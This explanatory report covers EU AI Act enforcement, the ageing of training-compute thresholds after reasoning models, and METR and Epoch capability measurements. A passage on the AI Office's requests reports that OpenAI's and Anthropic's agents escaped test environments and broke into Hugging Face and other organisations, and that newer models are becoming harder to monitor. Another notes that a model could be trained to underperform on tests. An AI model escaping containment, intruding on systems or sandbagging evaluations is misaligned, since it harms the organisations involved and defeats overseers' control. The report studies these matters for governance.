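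It is unclear how much those duties achieved before anyone could enforce them. In March 2026 an official at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that some smaller providers had been more forthcoming. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which explains some of the hesitation. Even so, August 2026, when enforcement was due to begin, probably mattered more to the companies that held back.

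### The parts meant to keep the law current

A delegated act lets the Commission change some details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. *Article 51, EU AI Act* requires it to amend the compute threshold in this way when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. A recital in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, an annotated copy of the Act, bases the original threshold on the state of the art when the Act entered into force. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. This process is quick by the standards of EU law, but the Commission can use it to change only the details the Act lists. Article 51 sets no date for reviewing the threshold.

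The code of practice is much broader. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, researchers and campaigners. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, who must examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. They must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test the model against that limit, normally with outside evaluators, and report the results to the AI Office. After a serious cybersecurity breach, they must submit a first report within five days.

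Signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Under the Act, as quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties.

The Act had called for the code by 2 May 2025. It appeared on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began. The Commission's template for training-data summaries came even closer to that start date. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, announced it on 28 July in *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025). The code still arrived in time to be of use, and it dealt with loss of control a year before that became a practical problem for the Commission.

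The European standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for technical standards to support the high-risk rules. Those rules make broad demands, for example that a system be accurate and robust. A standard turns such a demand into tests that an engineer can run, and a company that passes them is presumed to comply. National governments were also late in setting up the authorities to supervise high-risk systems.

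The AI Office existed before the Act entered into force, but its evaluation unit was still small when the enforcement powers began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Act provides for a panel of scientists who can alert the Office to systemic risks. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

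### The Omnibus: a failure or a correction?

In September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of the Act, still opposed any delay. She said the standards had to be ready and the national authorities in place (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

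The two legislatures had to finish the amendment before 2 August 2026, when the original high-risk duties would have started. They had hoped to agree in late April, but a disagreement over AI in products that already have their own safety laws delayed them, Mondaq (2026) reported. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The amendment took just over eight months, compared with more than 39 for the original Act.

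The Omnibus postponed the duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by 16 months and those for AI inside regulated products by 12. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, objects to the summary "the AI Act was delayed" on the grounds that the Omnibus added two bans and rolled back nothing already in force. That is nearly right, but the Omnibus did weaken one duty in force since February 2025. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they need only take measures to support that understanding.

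Critics see the delay as a failure to keep pace. The New York Times, in the reporting that Parekh relays, treats the Act as a cautionary tale, partly because of the postponed rules. The strongest evidence for that view is a provision that gets less attention than the new dates. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A company can therefore start selling a hiring system in November 2027 and go on selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Postponing the duties by 16 months gives companies that much longer to bring exempt systems to market. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

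The case that changing the dates was a sensible correction rests on the reasons Parliament and the Council give in the recitals. Without standards, guidance or supervisors, companies would have paid more to comply than expected, and authorities in different countries might have interpreted the rules differently. The European Commission described its wider aim as "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly implementation". The legislators also left most of the requirements unchanged. When nobody knows how to meet a requirement, it protects people poorly and favours large firms, which can afford lawyers to interpret it.

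The delay is weak evidence that AI outran the law. Most of the postponed duties concern uses that the drafters had foreseen in 2021, and they were delayed because standards were unfinished. The rules on general-purpose models, which did have to follow a fast-moving technology, were not postponed. The delay does show that EU institutions could not keep to their own timetable even for the part of the law they had understood from the start.

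Parliament and the Council added one of the new bans in response to a scandal around New Year 2026, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. The ban covers AI systems that produce intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material, and it applied from 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. That day, the Commission used its powers under a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Apple, Google and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services. The Commission's guidelines for the ban were still in draft and are open for comment until January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

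### First requests for information

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* estimates that this could exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A company that ignores a request for information or refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine of up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

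The AI Office sent its first formal requests about three weeks later, on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.) One set went to developers of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. So many companies still lacked an adequate summary a year after the duty began, which supports the suspicion that the unenforced duties had limited effect.

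It is a little unclear how binding these requests were. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, and the Act allows fines for failing to comply with them. But Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if its answer is misleading.

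In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing Euronews, that the Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, according to the European Commission's list of the panel's activities.

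On 6 November the Commission asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026)).

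It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents were being tested when they escaped. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's position that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This interpretation is strained because the Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it commercially, and an escape isn't commercial supply.

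The other answer is that the escapes are evidence of poor risk assessment. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) emphasises. Both companies already sell models with systemic risk in Europe, so they have duties under that article. But a duty attached to a model on sale may not extend to an unreleased one in the same laboratory. This reading has better support in the Act's text, but no court has ruled on either.

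The doubt stems from the Act's 2021 design as a product safety law. Such laws normally apply once a product is offered for sale. That works for toys and lifts, which can do little harm to the public before they leave the factory, but an AI agent with internet access can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

Even if the Act applies, the AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. Several European campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, made this point in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk. They asked for the means to check providers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to go beyond requesting information by running its own evaluations, imposing fines and ordering removal from the market.

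OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the Commission's questions on 24 November. In December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, although earlier headlines had called this an investigation. The Commission had not fined any provider of a general-purpose model. Formal proceedings could lead to a confrontation with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

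## Reasoning models and rules based on training compute (2024 to 2026)

The AI Act's heavier duties depend mostly on whether a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. On 12 September 2024, six weeks after the Act entered into force, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model. It was much better at mathematics and programming than OpenAI's earlier models, mostly because of methods that added little to its training compute.

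### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Anyone who knows the size of a language model and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in its training text. The 6 accounts for the operations needed to make a prediction and then adjust the weights. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 of them.

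*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of using training compute as the measure. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they know the compute in advance, and a regulator can ask for precautions before the model exists. A cloud provider can check the amount without seeing the model's design. A developer who cuts compute without finding a better method gets a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold spares small firms. On optimistic assumptions about chip rental, Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run, excluding staff and experiments.

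Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk because it is connected to harm through three inexact links. More compute lowers a model's loss, a lower loss usually makes the model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm.

The 2023 US executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and California and New York later used 10^26 in their own laws. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. Heim and Koessler identified four models, including GPT-4, that had crossed or probably crossed the EU's lower threshold. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that none of these policies explained why it chose its threshold rather than a higher or lower one.

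### The turn to reasoning

OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company reported that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to reason about each question. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model.

OpenAI plotted accuracy against computation on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means that each equal gain requires multiplying the computation again. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that brute force can produce a similar line, so the charts give little evidence of how much better o1's method was. (The article's own guess is that it was better.)

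The Chinese company DeepSeek then showed how little training compute a strong reasoning model could need. It released a base model, V3, in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, in January 2025. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, and later said that turning V3 into R1 cost less than $300,000. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed about as well as o1 in mathematics, so one of the world's strongest reasoning models was well below the threshold.

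OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until then, each new GPT model had used more than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend.

Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training, the work done on a model after pre-training, had become a better investment. Developers had typically spent 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, they could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, though this is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needed $20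 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but competition didn't leave it enough time for the extra experiments.

Other developers also limited the size of their training runs. Epoch AI estimates that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Had they followed the 5-fold yearly growth of the largest training runs, they would have used about 56 times GPT-4's compute. Outside estimates usually put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model trained with three times as much would have used about 6 × 10^25. Such a model would exceed the EU threshold but fall below a threshold of 10^26.

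Compute is still a good guide when comparing models built in similar ways at about the same time. In the newsletter article *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models, whose training methods differed little because Meta released them within eight months. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, did at least as well as the trend predicted. A law, however, needs a guide that also works across different methods and years.

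Epoch AI expected the shift away from size to be temporary. Developers were expanding reasoning training by up to ten times every four months, and they could not keep up that pace for much more than a year before reasoning training took up most of their training budget. Data that OpenAI released in November 2026 on its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, fit that forecast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large improvement by GPT-6.2. Perplexity also improves with better algorithms, so the data don't show how much of the improvement came from extra compute. OpenAI also admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

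### Four ways a threshold ages

Better algorithms cut the compute that a given capability requires. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP takes

C(t) = 10^25 / r^t

| Yearly reduction (r) | Compute needed after three years | Cost at 10^25 FLOP for $7 million | Years until it falls below 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^24 | $880,000 | 6.6 |
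| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 | $260,000 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 | $32,000 | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^21 | $1,700 | 1.7 |

Cheaper chips reduce the cost further. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of computation per dollar every 2.1 years, which would bring the $260,000 down to less than $100,000. The last column matters because the EU's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose only from 10^23 FLOP, as the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains. If the compute required fell 6-fold each year, then within three years a model as capable as those the law first presumed to pose systemic risk would take too little compute to count as general-purpose.

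Nobody knows which row is right. The estimates in the first section range from 2-fold to MIRI's 60-fold, and the widest intervals include no progress. The lower rows are also unlikely to hold for a developer with a small budget. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest improvements saved much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so an average from frontier models may understate the compute a small laboratory needs to catch up.

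Hooker's evidence that small models are catching up has a different weakness, which is that it compares numbers of parameters rather than training compute. Between 2022 and 2024, the best score on a public leaderboard for models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77%. She also notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so by the formula above Falcon took only about five times as much compute. That is still a real saving, but much smaller than the parameter counts suggest.

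Every existing threshold depends on training compute, and none attaches a duty to the computation a model uses when it answers, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate that computation. A customer can increase this computation by paying for longer reasoning or by having the model make many attempts and keeping the best. Hooker adds that someone can paste specialised biological data into a prompt, giving the model knowledge that its training compute doesn't reflect.

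The thresholds also differ in how they treat reinforcement learning and other post-training. Heim and Koessler, writing before o1, advised regulators to leave post-training out of the compute count because it usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. At tenfold growth every four months, that share would reach 100% in eight months. The AI Act's definition has held up better on this point, because a recital had already said that training compute should include fine-tuning and other work to improve a model before its release.

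In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model (the student) on examples produced by a large one (the teacher) to pass on what the large model has learned. DeepSeek published six smaller models trained on R1's worked answers. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's analysis, points out that a student can be nearly as capable as a teacher trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, even though the student's own training uses less than that. The AI Act's recital counts the compute used to generate synthetic data but doesn't mention the much larger amount used to train the teacher. Fine-tuning someone else's model takes even less compute, typically under 1% of the amount used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

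Although these methods let capable models stay below the compute threshold, more models are crossing it as training budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models trained above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number added rising each year. The forecasts assume that training compute keeps growing. Each additional model above 10^25 means risk assessments for its developer and reports for the AI Office to read, although many of the models will be well behind the frontier by then.

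A regulator therefore has reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. As algorithms improve, a lower threshold would keep covering the same capabilities, but it would also bring universities and start-ups under the rules. Heim and Koessler add that society may adapt to a capability, for instance if defenders use AI to fix software faster than attackers can exploit it, and that the threshold could then stay the same or rise even as algorithms improve.

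### Hooker's criticism and the case for a first filter

Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, concludes that the thresholds as written are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A fixed limit works for a stable quantity such as blood alcohol, but the relationship between compute and performance changes every year. Forecasts of loss, like the one OpenAI made for GPT-4, also don't show which dangerous abilities will appear at which model size.

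She also finds the compute count poorly defined. The rules don't specify how to treat a product that combines several models, and a developer could avoid the US order's lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. At least one biological model had already exceeded that threshold sixfold without seeming more dangerous than earlier ones.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this but think that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. They want compute to serve only as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer examination. Tests of what a model can do should then determine which safeguards it needs, and a developer whose model proves harmless should be free to drop its precautions. They also want regulators to reconsider the threshold at least every couple of months.

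Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* similarly argues that without a compute threshold, start-ups would have to test models that nobody seriously suspects of being dangerous. It suggests setting the threshold between GPT-4's training compute and the amount then expected for GPT-5, and letting regulators raise it if testing found nothing dangerous. GPT-5 then used less compute than expected, so it could have fallen below the threshold despite being more capable than GPT-4, depending on where the threshold was set.

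The filter argument is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because those models can be exempted after later tests. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, which may never reach those tests. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error when the purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, and reasoning models made that error more likely.

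The US order had no way to cover individual models below its compute threshold, but the AI Act does. The Act targets models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced, so the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as the quality of its training data and its number of users. The Commission could have done this with a model like R1. But staff in a small office must first notice such a model and make the case, whereas a developer whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks.

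Both sides cited the same estimate, that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. Hooker treated this as a flaw in the thresholds. Heim and Koessler suggested a safety margin of about a factor of ten and doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations. By Epoch AI's rough figure of a tenfold saving, they were right about the generations, because OpenAI had usually increased compute about 100-fold from one to the next. But that saving alone would use up the whole margin, leaving no room for longer reasoning or for better algorithms in later years.

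The promised revisions have been slow. The US order required the Commerce Department to update its threshold regularly, but the order ended before the first update. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still gave the EU threshold as 10^25.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically, like the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60% of median income. A regulator would rank each year's models on several measures of risk and examine the top 5 to 10%, which would guarantee it a steady supply of models to learn from. But danger isn't relative the way poverty is. If this year's middling model can do what last year's best could, it is just as dangerous, yet a percentile threshold would exempt it. Developers also couldn't tell before training whether a model would be covered, because that would depend on what other developers released.

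### Regulating the company, or testing the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers rather than particular models. They compare this with American regulation of banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly. A system's abilities increasingly come from its scaffolding and the computation used to run it, which a definition based on one model's training misses. A duty on the company could cover all of these, as well as models still in testing, where it is uncertain whether the AI Act applies.

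Lawmakers still have to decide which companies count as large. Revenue is easy to check because companies already keep accounts, and a revenue threshold doesn't become obsolete when there is a breakthrough in algorithms. California uses both revenue and training compute, reserving its strictest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue test misses laboratories that are funded by investors and sell little. DeepSeek, which a Chinese hedge fund finances, shows that such a laboratory can get close to the frontier. A test based on spending would cover more of these laboratories, but no test of size can cover a small team that builds something dangerous with little money.

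Capability tests measure danger most directly, and Heim and Koessler want them to determine the final safeguards. But they make a poor first trigger for regulation, because nobody can run them until the model exists, and by then its weights are already worth stealing. Failing to elicit an ability also doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Small changes in a question's wording can change the result, and a company that wants to stay unregulated can choose easy tests or train the model to do badly on them.

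Another possible measure is effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the gains from better algorithms. In principle, this corrects for the ageing shown in the table above. But researchers disagree on which measure of performance to use, and an outsider would need a company's trade secrets to check the result, so Heim and Koessler advise regulators against it for now. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based partly on perplexity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms, but not the reasoning training that made o1 possible.

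Compute is easier to check before training than any of these replacements. A law would do better to keep a compute threshold for early notice of the largest training runs, put general duties on the biggest developers, and give a regulator the power and staff to test any model that seems unusually capable. California and the EU each have parts of this arrangement.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

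A rule that binds only a few firms can contain a capability only until others have it. That period was short for o1, as DeepSeek released R1's weights for anyone to download on 20 January 2025, just over four months after the o1 preview. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* expects any frontier capability to become "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year", based on open models that can run on a personal computer. Larger open models, which need more expensive hardware, should be at least as close to the frontier. However, this comparison uses benchmarks, and an open model that matches a closed one on published tests may still do worse on long, unfamiliar tasks.

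A year is shorter than the legal delays described in the previous section. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply 28 months after GPT-4's release, more than twice as long as Epoch AI expects a frontier capability to stay restricted. Lowering the EU threshold to 10^24 would bring a model like V3 under the presumption, but it would also cover many other developers. Regulators still could not recall weights that people have already downloaded.

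Rules on the leading firms still provide a useful early warning. If tests show that a new closed model can find serious flaws in widely used software, the government has perhaps a year before people can do the same with a model that no company supervises. In that time, software makers can repair the flaws. Preparations that take longer, such as new laboratory controls against biological weapons, would have to begin before the tests find anything.

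Having a model's weights also doesn't give a user the computing power to use them fully. Reasoning models do more calculation per answer, so someone with a single computer can run one slow agent, while a firm with a data centre can run thousands at once. This limits what most people can do with an open model, though less so as chips get cheaper and distillation produces smaller models that reason nearly as well.

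## Measuring the growth of capabilities (2023 to 2026)

Reasoning models made training compute a weaker predictor of performance, so measuring progress required testing the models. Most tests become too easy before they can show a trend. One example is GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In Epoch AI's records, Anthropic's Claude 2 answered 35% correctly in July 2023, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Two years later, xAI's Grok 4 answered 87% correctly, which left later models little room to show improvement.

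Researchers respond by writing harder tests. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe two in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Humanity's Last Exam collects very difficult questions from experts in more than 100 fields, and the best score rose from about 5% to about 25% during 2025. FrontierMath contains problems that take experts hours or days, and the best score rose from about 10% to about 25% over the same period. By September 2026, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, had declared even its hardest tier saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish models.

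### One scale for many tests

Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index (ECI) to get a long trend out of short-lived tests. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0% on a hard benchmark, so no single benchmark can rank models across several years. The index relies on models that have taken more than one. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

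expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. This puts two models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index and the best model in August 2026 scored 162.5, an average rise of about 11 points a year. The recent rise has been faster, at 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate and 16.4 since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

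Epoch AI also checked separate measures and found that progress had sped up on three of them, mostly in programming and mathematics, where laboratories have concentrated their reinforcement learning. There was no similar speed-up on WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools. But that test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be easy to miss.

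An ECI point has no meaning outside the index, so nobody can tell from a 14-point gain what a new model will be able to do that the old one couldn't.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, chose a unit that people already understand. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, introduced the time horizon, which is measured in human working time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the method in detail:

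1. METR assembles a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The suite introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, from a few seconds of human work to about 30 hours.
2. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's human time. For 29% of the tasks it could not get enough valid timings, so it uses an expert's figure.
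3. Each model attempts each task several times without help, and the scoring program records success or failure. The time the model itself takes plays no part.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, with success falling as human time rises.
5. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and again at 80%.

The suite has to cover a wide range of difficulty because no single set of tasks could measure both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and the models of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR first combined three sets of tasks. The easiest set had 66 single-step tasks lasting 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest was designed so that most experts could make progress in eight hours.

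The curve in step 4 is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, p is the model's chance of success, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. α measures the model's overall strength, and β measures how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so the left side is ln 4, or 1.386. The 50% horizon is therefore 2^(1.386/β) times as long as the 80% horizon, a ratio that depends only on β.

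The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the first suite. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, or 2^3.42, so β is 1.386 / 3.42, about 0.41. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.41), or about two-thirds.

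| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 h 12 min | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 2 h 25 min | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 4 h 49 min | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 9 h 38 min | 0.67 to 1 | 40% |

With a slope this shallow, the choice of success rate affects the horizon as much as two years of progress would if the horizon doubled every seven months. The shallow slope also makes the curve useless at very high success rates. Extending it to 99% gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about seven seconds, even though METR found in March 2025 that earlier models almost always succeeded on tasks of up to four minutes.

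A model with a 50% horizon of five hours is closer to one that reliably does half of all five-hour tasks and reliably fails the rest than to one with an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. A user who learns which tasks the model can do therefore gets far more dependable work than the 50% figure suggests. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), repeated runs can also reveal how often an agent goes wrong partway through a task it could have done, which the curve alone can't.

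### From four minutes to a working week

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives most of the series.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (upper limit over 20 hours) |
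| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The intervals are widest for the newest models because the suite contained too few tasks that those models failed. METR needs tasks on either side of a model's horizon to locate it, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

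Noise in the measurements also makes the doubling time uncertain. The time horizon grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is actually 5 hours, the doubling time is 5.6 months, and if it is 66 hours, 3.5 months. METR stopped updating the chart after adding Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, 14 months after the chart began.

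In March 2025, METR first estimated the doubling time at about 7 months, averaged over six years. METR considered one to four doublings a year plausible and noted that the trend since 2024 looked faster. That August, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. By 2026, the usual estimate was four months.

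When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

On 20 November 2026 METR published a larger revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite. The exponential trend held. Citing the technology news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In March 2025 METR had expected agents to handle a wide range of week-long tasks in two to four years if the old trend continued. On the kind of task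 METR uses, agents reached that length in about 20 months.

A doubling time of 7 months means growth of about 3.3-fold a year, while 3.6 months means 10-fold. If a rule takes effect 24 months after a problem appears, task length would grow about 100-fold in the meantime at the faster rate, more than the 64-fold in the first section's example.

The ECI indicates a similar pace. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon has doubled with each rise of about five ECI points, so 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year to a doubling every 3.7 months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five-point figure comes from METR's own results and both measures rely heavily on programming tests.

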